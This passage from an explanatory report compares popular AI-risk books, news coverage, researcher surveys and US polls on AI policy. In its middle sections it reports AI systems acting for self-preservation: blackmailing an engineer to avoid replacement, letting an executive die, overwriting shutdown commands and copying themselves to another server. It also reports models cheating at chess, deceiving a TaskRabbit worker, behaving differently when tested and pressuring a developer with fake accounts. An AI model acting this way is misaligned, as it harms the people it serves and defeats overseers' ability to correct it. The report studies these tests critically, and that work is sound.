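The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average importance would have dropped to 4.5 and its score to

4.5 × 4.25 ≈ 19.13

which would have moved it from first place to a tie for fourth. The general pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while the mathematical theory of how models learn came near the bottom. The most widely rated areas, with 14 to 16 raters each, were also about testing.

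Some areas, including several kinds of computer security, scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. One was stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Four specialists gave this an average of 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. They doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

Respondents chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own. The survey also can't distinguish specialists who fear extinction from those who fear a major cyberattack, because both count as severe harm. Finding out which harms researchers fear most would require asking them directly.

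### What worries AI researchers most

In 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because it suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. The survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, read the answers and sorted most of them into categories by hand. The table shows nine of the 50 categories.

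| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentrated power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Deskilling | 2.3% |

No single worry dominated. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One researcher worried about people using AI much stupider than HAL 9000 for their own benefit, and said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence. Existential risk came 16th, and researchers in universities and in industry mentioned it at about the same rate.

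That ranking depends partly on how Karanam divided up the answers. Alignment and control were counted separately from catastrophe, but many people worry about them because they fear a catastrophe. Together, the two categories could cover up to 7.4 percent of answers, slightly more than jobs. The true figure may be lower because many answers belonged to more than one category (the percentages in the full list add up to about 137). Karanam acknowledges that the coding involved subjective judgement.

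Experts have also estimated some of the dangers from human use of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52 percent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. The median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, under rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

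The London survey asked people only for their greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction might still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. So that answer doesn't show that a researcher thinks extinction is unlikely.

### How likely do AI researchers think extinction is?

The best-known estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on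 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

The two figures differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 53 percent. The middle answer is 5 percent, but the average is

(1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 53) / 5 = 16.2 percent

A newspaper could truthfully print either number, and readers would come away with quite different ideas of how worried researchers are.

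The wording of the question mattered too. AI Impacts randomly gave some participants a version that asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in any way, yet the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. The medians exaggerate the difference between the two groups, since 51 percent of those asked the narrower question and 47 percent of those asked the broader one gave at least 10 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

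Critics have questioned who took part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to leading conferences on AI and ethics that the survey hadn't covered. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get fewer emails. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

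People who already feared extinction may also have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says this probably happened, but couldn't have produced the 5 percent median. The invitation didn't mention risk, and participants who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also means that some of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

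AI Impacts rates its methods above those of the London team, whose response rate was 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own survey. It is judging its own work, but a higher response rate does leave less room for bias. Still, most of the people contacted for each survey did not respond.

Other groups have given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, was 0.38 percent. Both figures cover only extinction, which partly explains why they are lower, since people could lose power permanently without dying out.

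The 2023 answers are also becoming outdated. Participants thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and AI agents can already do it. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The survey also shows why researchers' worries should be measured separately from their work. AI Impacts summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but participants didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent.

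Their concerns resemble the London team's. When asked about 11 possible harms over the next thirty years, 86 percent of participants said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. More than half also thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. So a typical participant could hold that view and worry more about deepfakes while still seeing a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

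### Safety researchers who have given their own odds

In autumn 2026, several safety researchers gave much higher estimates than the 2023 median. Hubinger's was above 10 percent within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

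In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". People might survive a takeover, and "high" could mean 20 percent to one listener and 80 percent to another.

The deadlines make the numerical estimates even further apart than they look. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would come to about 1 percent a year:

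1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.01

A 70 percent chance over three years would come to about 33 percent a year:

1 − 0.3^(1/3) ≈ 0.33

But Williams assumed that governments and companies would do nothing to slow AI down, and Hubinger may not have. Someone who thought a slowdown was likely could accept Williams's figure and still give a much lower overall estimate.

These researchers also aren't a representative sample of any group. They chose to speak publicly when extinction was in the news, and a colleague who put the risk at 1 percent would have been less newsworthy. Even a random sample of safety researchers would probably give higher estimates than AI researchers in general, because fear of a catastrophe is a common reason for entering the field. Safety researchers have also usually thought about the question for longer, so their higher estimates could reflect either better knowledge or the views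 they started with.

Safety specialists can't have had much effect on the 2023 median. Only 10.3 percent of participants said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI safety community. O'Brien and colleagues did survey specialists, but about research priorities. Asking the 515 people they invited the AI Impacts question would be a simple way to find out whether Hubinger's estimate is typical.

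## Where do popular and technical accounts differ, and why?

Popular AI warnings and technical safety research both cover loss of control, but otherwise concentrate on different harms. Popular authors write about skills, identity and the power of companies. Safety researchers spend much of their time on reliability, measurement and security, which popular authors rarely mention.

| | Books on losing control | Books on skill, identity and power | News, 2022–2024 | Technical safety research |
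|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm comes first? | Loss of control, extinction | Deskilling, worse work, identity harm, concentrated power | Job loss, false information, privacy, bias | Unreliable models, misuse, tests and monitors that fail |
| What causes it? | Wrong goals, racing companies | Employers, owners, designers | Depends on the outlet's politics | Flawed training, attackers, weak safeguards |
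| When? | Within decades, perhaps years | Already happening | Mostly the present | Now, or with the next models |
| How certain? | From low (Bostrom) to very high (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Moderate to high | Little coded evidence | High about a result, low about what follows from it |
| What remedy? | Redesign, containment or a ban | Better design, stronger institutions, resistance to bosses | Little coded evidence | Better training, testing and monitoring |
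| Basis for the column | Close reading, publishers' descriptions | Close reading, reviews, publishers' descriptions | Coded articles | Coded papers up to 2023, joint agendas, a survey of specialists |

Only the news column and part of the research column come from counting. A different dozen books could change the first two columns.

### Harm by harm

On loss of control, popular authors usually start with a future machine and ask what it would do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that people don't behave like this. Someone sent for coffee doesn't first gather the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. Russell used a coffee-fetching robot to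 argue the opposite. But a person fetching coffee also wants many other things, such as keeping their friends and staying out of prison, so Mitchell's example is weak evidence about how a machine with one overriding goal would behave. The underlying dispute is about whether training produces such machines.

Researchers start with models they can test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. In one, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong program.

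Results like these can show that a model is able to do something. Hinton's claim also depends on what Summerfield and colleagues call propensity, a tendency to do it without being told to. Their team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes the risk seriously but thinks most of the experiments can't settle the question.

Deskilling is Carr's main subject, but few AI researchers in the London survey named it as their greatest worry, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus has no policy area for it. Identity harm is even harder to find in technical work. The nearest topic is probably mental health, where researchers study whether a chatbot makes its users worse, but an engineer who feels useless because the AI is good at his job isn't mentally ill. Some researchers in the survey did name concentrated power, but they can't fix it by retraining a model.

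The most common topic in the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted was noisy or unusual data, which would be hard to sell to general readers. Carr comes closest to covering reliability, but he writes more about pilots than about autopilots. Someone who knew AI only from these books would know little about how researchers test a model or why a good result can mislead them.

### The blackmail test

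A widely reported experiment appeared in Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that the company was about to replace the model, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. It could accept being replaced or try blackmail, and it usually chose blackmail.

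The following month, Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the results for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

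In a more extreme version, where an executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert, most of the models would cancel it and let him die.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. They called the emergency version "extremely contrived". The 96 percent rate of blackmail applies only once a model is in this predicament, which may almost never arise. If one AI office assistant in a million ever faced it, and behaved as Claude Opus 4 did in the test, there would be about one case of blackmail per million assistants.

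Summerfield and colleagues go further, arguing that the researchers wrote a story that encouraged blackmail and then reported the blackmail as a finding. They compare such tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered. The comparison is a little unfair, because a well-trained model should refuse to blackmail anyone, however confusing its instructions are. But they are right that the test can't show how often models would blackmail someone outside the story.

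Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that this experiment was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". So a technical team designed it partly as a popular warning.

### What journalists and authors kept

Six news items are far too few to count as a sample, but they suggest that reporters usually mentioned the tests' limits and headline writers usually left them out. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), is the exception because it mentions the simulations. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), has no such qualification. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", but only in the body of the article. Nolan explained the limits at length, but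 the headline gave the highest rate. Fox 5 DC's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, could easily be about a real event, although the article calls the executives fictional.

The television programme 60 Minutes did better in some ways. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, which summarises the broadcast, mentions the fake company and Claude's lack of options, and adds that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic tested it again. But it leaves out the blackmail rates. It also says that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, then reports that researchers found activity inside it that they "identified as panic", which must have confused some viewers.

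Popular authors have described similar tests less carefully. In 2024, Harari told American television audiences how GPT-4 had got past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. As Quanta Magazine points out, Harari didn't mention that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it a false name and a credit card. Summerfield and colleagues add that the model couldn't browse the web, so a researcher did it. But Harari may not have known any of this, because OpenAI's published account also omitted the prompts and the human help.

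In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton similarly described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned of its replacement, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, which had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Soares was more careful, and warned Bateman that the systems in such tests might only have been role-playing.

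### What later models do

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company achieved this. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma in these and Claude only gave advice.

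The result from the advice conversations is more reassuring because those conversations don't resemble the test. Anthropic had trained two earlier models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios that did resemble it. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever used blackmail afterwards, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model resorted to blackmail because its safety training hadn't covered the situation, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They suspect the source was science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended values, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

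The Next Web reported this research under the headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The research showed that stories about good AI help, but it is only a suspicion that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. If the suspicion is correct, fiction about evil AI helped produce the behaviour that journalists then reported as evidence that AI is frightening.

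A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Kutasov and colleagues call their result "not a guarantee of safety", since Claude might do harm in situations they haven't tested. Claude might also recognise the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

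XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve the code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. Mitchell had argued months earlier that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

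### Two ways to write about what nobody knows

Kutasov and colleagues list what they don't understand, including why a model learns its values better from documents than from chats. Popular books have no convention of listing such gaps, and Meyer's close reading of *Homo Deus* and *Life 3.0* shows how differently the two books handle the unknown.

Harari presents humanity's end as inevitable, and writes that "people like you and me" will not be able to comprehend what follows. He hardly discusses how AI systems work and relies on analogies, such as comparing Elvis Presley to a pharaoh, each of whom had a human body and a far more important brand. Meyer also notices that Harari calls his own forecasts predictions but calls those of AI enthusiasts prophecies. In *Nexus*, Harari admits that he had no background in computer science when *Homo Deus* gave him a reputation as an AI expert.

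Tegmark tells readers what is not yet known. He proposes four conditions that he considers necessary for a machine to be conscious, such as being able to store and process a lot of information, but leaves open whether they would be enough. He also asks readers to choose among twelve possible futures, including one where AI is a benevolent dictator and another where it keeps humans like zoo animals.

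Meyer prefers Tegmark, partly because Tegmark is friendlier to science. But Tegmark is sure of some things too, and he expects science to solve the mystery of consciousness eventually. An author who admits uncertainty can also support strong remedies. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded, published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two approaches. They are as sure of the outcome as Harari, but they present the story of Sable as only one way it could happen, and they ask readers to help prevent it.

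### Why the accounts differ

The difficulty of measuring some risks may explain how researchers treat extinction, since nobody can run a trial of it, but it doesn't explain why deskilling is still marginal in technical safety research. Researchers have already measured lost skills with exam scores and detection rates. Academic journals also publish claims about risks that can't be measured. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would strike.

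Another possible explanation is that funders decide what research covers. AI companies employ many safety researchers and have little reason to fund studies of their own power. If that were the whole explanation, university researchers should have studied it instead. But Bareis and colleagues found that university researchers' papers rarely considered the power of big technology companies either. This is only a partial test, because they searched for papers on existential risk, and scholars who study monopolies would probably publish elsewhere.

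Who does the research may matter as much as the money. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that its members have argued that superintelligence could come soon. They add that, as far as they could tell, none of the main studies had been formally peer reviewed. People who expect AI to deceive them will naturally look for deception before more ordinary risks, such as boredom among radiologists who use AI.

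The employee's explanation, that the exercise was aimed at policymakers, seems more likely than Quanta Magazine's, which suggests that companies publish alarming results because fear is good advertising. Few businesses would want an office assistant with a 96 percent blackmail rate. However, the employee's explanation is also more flattering to the company the employee works for.

There is better evidence that vividness affects what reaches the public. In the June 2025 tests, models also leaked confidential documents in a simulated case of corporate espionage. Both findings had the same researchers, funder and publication, but Nolan's headline was about blackmail and Fox 5 DC's was about blackmail and death. The blackmail involved an affair, which is easier to picture than a leaked file. But vividness can't explain why the most common harms in news coverage were ones like job loss and false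 information, or why Carr wrote a book about pilots slowly losing their skills.

The action an author wants taken explains more of the pattern. Researchers can change training data, so they look for harms that come from training. Readers can't retrain Claude, but they can vote, join a union or refuse to use a tool, so popular authors have reason to write about harms that politics or refusal might reduce. This would explain why deskilling, identity and company power are prominent in books but marginal in technical work, since the remedies depend mostly on employers, schools and legislators.

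This explanation also predicts that researchers will take up a social harm once they can treat it as a fault in the model. That is roughly what happened with flattery, which developers can address by changing how they train their chatbots. But authors don't always choose the harm to suit the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the technical problem, decided that nobody would solve it in time, and so came to want a ban.

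### Do books distort, and do researchers neglect?

Critics who accuse popular books of distorting the risks have a good case when an author leaves out the prompt a model was given. A reader who doesn't know that researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone will misjudge what it did, however serious the wider danger is. The charge is weaker against books about work and power. For example, Doctorow's complaint about bosses would still apply even if Anthropic made sure Claude never deceived or threatened anyone again. Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this defence, because a technical fix would remove the harm they describe.

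Journalists also sometimes find harms before researchers do. Allaham and colleagues credit reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. They argue that reporters can find problems that companies' own researchers may have reason to avoid. Journalists have often done this kind of investigation better than they have reported laboratory tests.

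Safety researchers can reasonably answer the opposite charge, that they neglect social harms, by pointing out that other people study them. Doctors have looked for deskilling, education researchers have tested AI tutors, and psychologists have studied identity. A specialist in monitoring programs would probably do this research less well.

The answer works less well for company power, because company power affects whether people can keep control of AI. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on AI escaping human control seldom discuss infrastructure or politics. Yet whether anyone could switch off a dangerous system depends partly on who owns the data centre, what they would lose by shutting it down, and whether a government could make them.

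## Which AI risks worry the public, and which policies does it support?

Most Americans are already worried about AI, and they support nearly every safety rule that pollsters describe to them. But support for stopping AI development ranges from about a fifth of respondents to nearly two-thirds, depending mostly on which other options the poll offers.

### How worried Americans are

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer.

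Far more people give a positive answer when a question has no middle option. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. The two questions differ in other ways, but many of the 34 percent would probably have chosen a middle option if the poll had offered one.

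Concern has grown since 2021, when Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one. The ratio is now more than five to one. A change in wording may account for some of the growth, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave harmless examples such as recognising speech.

It is tempting to use such polls to judge what happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction on the evening news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives a figure of 63 percent for February. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, got 64 percent in the last week of September. It looks as though nothing changed. But 16 percent of Pew's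 respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, too slow, about right) account for nearly everyone. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75 percent

Whether AP-NORC's 64 percent is a fall depends on how unsure people would have answered if they had picked a side, which can't be determined from the two polls. The fall is 11 points if they would have split like everyone else, but there was none if nearly all of them would have chosen "about right".

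Comparing results from the same pollster is safer. Quinnipiac asked the same question about harm and good in March and September, and the share expecting more harm was practically unchanged, at 55 percent and then 53 percent. A general question like this could still miss a rise in the fear of extinction.

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 61 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at 39 percent.

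The parties may also be moving apart. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. President Trump had opposed a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. Differences between the pollsters and their answer options could also explain part of the wider gap, so confirming a shift would require another YouGov poll with the same question.

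### Which harms people put first

Job loss is a recurring concern in polls. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control, compared with only about half for promoting innovation.

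One person can hold both fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), said his main concern was losing his job. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

Pollsters who ask about one harm at a time therefore tend to find a majority worried about each. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The answers were almost the same for all six:

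| Risk of superhuman AI | A good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|
| Extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Systems that become impossible to control | 66% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Systems that improve beyond human intervention | 64% |
| A transformation of society and its values | 61% |

The table does not show which harm people would want a government to deal with first. Respondents also liked many of the benefits. For example, 67 percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

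When a Quinnipiac poll in September asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. AI researchers in the University College London survey had similar priorities.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk. That is fair if the risk can be tiny, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, or whether they worry about it more than about everyday problems such as paying rent.

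In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and executives signed it. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled a sample of Americans on the statement, about six in ten agreed and about a quarter disagreed. Those who disagreed most often said that other problems were more pressing, and fewer rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction. A better argument about superintelligence might not persuade someone who accepts that the danger is possible but thinks climate change is more urgent.

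People can be very concerned about AI even when its salience, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues, is low. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of AI risk, surveyed people in five countries. About 60 percent worried about what AI would do to relationships and 57 percent about jobs, yet AI ranked low among the issues that mattered to them. That was more than a year before Coxon resigned, and AI may well have moved up since. To find out, a poll would have to ask people to rank AI against issues like prices and healthcare.

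People also see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin. Almost half (48.6 percent) called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 percent said the same about the risk to themselves. They published the results in June 2026 but ran the survey in October 2025, before 2026's biggest news about AI.

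Eom and colleagues also asked the question that comes closest to identity harm. Of their respondents, 64.4 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Some may share Vallor's fear that people will start to measure themselves against machines, while others may have been thinking of fake videos.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) asked American voters and AI experts about 18 risks, from biased software to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies. AI has advanced so much since then that neither group's estimates should be read as current.

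### Support for particular policies

The most detailed recent poll on policy is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the exact questions. The wording matters a good deal because the pollsters gave arguments for and against most individual proposals, but for some they only asked whether people agreed with a statement.

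| Proposal | For | Against | Did voters see arguments on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | No |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% | No |
| Safety tests before release, required by law | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 14% | Yes |
| A formal government safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
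| Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 16% | Yes |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% | Yes |

The two most popular proposals were the only ones presented without a counterargument. They might have been the most popular even with one, since it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch. But voters answered without hearing that an off switch might be expensive, or that engineers don't yet know how to guarantee one. Another statement, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" and Congress should address it, got 84 percent agreement. It combines a claim about AI with a policy, so someone who doubted the claim but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no answer that fit their view.

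The institute's best-known result has a similar weakness. When voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, they chose standards by 78 to 8 percent. The institute told them that standards would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. For no regulation, it said only that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and that producers would face no new rules. It didn't mention innovation, competition with China or red tape, although it says that it generally paired each option against its strongest objection.

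In another question, the pollsters did mention red tape and slower innovation, and compared safety review to the way the government checks new drugs. Respondents still preferred review to a light-touch approach, by 68 to 20 percent. Most people therefore support review even when the question is fairer, but the opposition is more than twice as large as on the earlier question.

Support for standards was even higher in Quinnipiac's September poll. Eighty-six percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed.

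### How many people want to stop?

The AI Policy Institute also tested what it called a ban. Under this proposal, it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. That is much closer to a pause. Several other polls have asked about something similar:

| Poll | What people could choose | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Rate an immediate pause, and rate other policies separately | Just under two-thirds |
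| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | One of four options, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The proposals, dates and samples differ, but the two figures from the AI Policy Institute come from a single survey and describe the ban in almost the same words. The ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 percent and lost to standards by 21 to 66. Since only 21 percent chose it over standards, at least

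63 − 21 = 42 percent

of voters picked the ban over having no rules but did not pick it over standards. Two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first question were therefore using it to vote against something else.

People in Bryson Gillette's survey could support as many policies as they liked, which explains the apparent contradiction in its result. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and many of them must also have supported the pause. A newspaper could accurately report either that most Americans want a pause or that most would prefer something milder.

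Support for banning new data centres also depends on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and local data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When they could choose data centres with safeguards, including safety requirements and help for workers, 47 percent did so and 38 percent chose the ban.

The institute also reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a local data centre with safeguards, but the only other option they were given was a data centre without safeguards. When voters could refuse both, 44 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose the one with safeguards, and another 44 percent of Democrats wanted no data centre.

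Fewer people support a permanent ban. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed. About 27 percent of the Wisconsin respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, let people choose several policies from a list. A ban on using AI was picked by 17.7 percent, while 39.9 percent picked taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the money out to everyone.

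Yudkowsky and Soares propose an indefinite ban that governments might enforce with military strikes. None of these poll questions describes such a ban, so support for a temporary ban doesn't show that voters support theirs.

### Polls by organisations that want regulation

Some of these polls come from groups with an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute says its polling is independent. But its *New Polling*, which announces results from battleground districts, quotes an official of a group called the AI Policy Network, who calls the results "our polling" and says they show "why we need AI legislation now".

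Other polls broadly support the AI Policy Institute's results. The institute found 56 percent of voters more concerned than excited about AI, close to Pew's 52 percent. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found more support for safety standards than the institute did. In 2023, the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers.

A sponsor probably has more influence over which questions people get. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, which helps check whether wording matters, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. But the survey had no question on whether voters would rather Congress spent its time on AI or housing.

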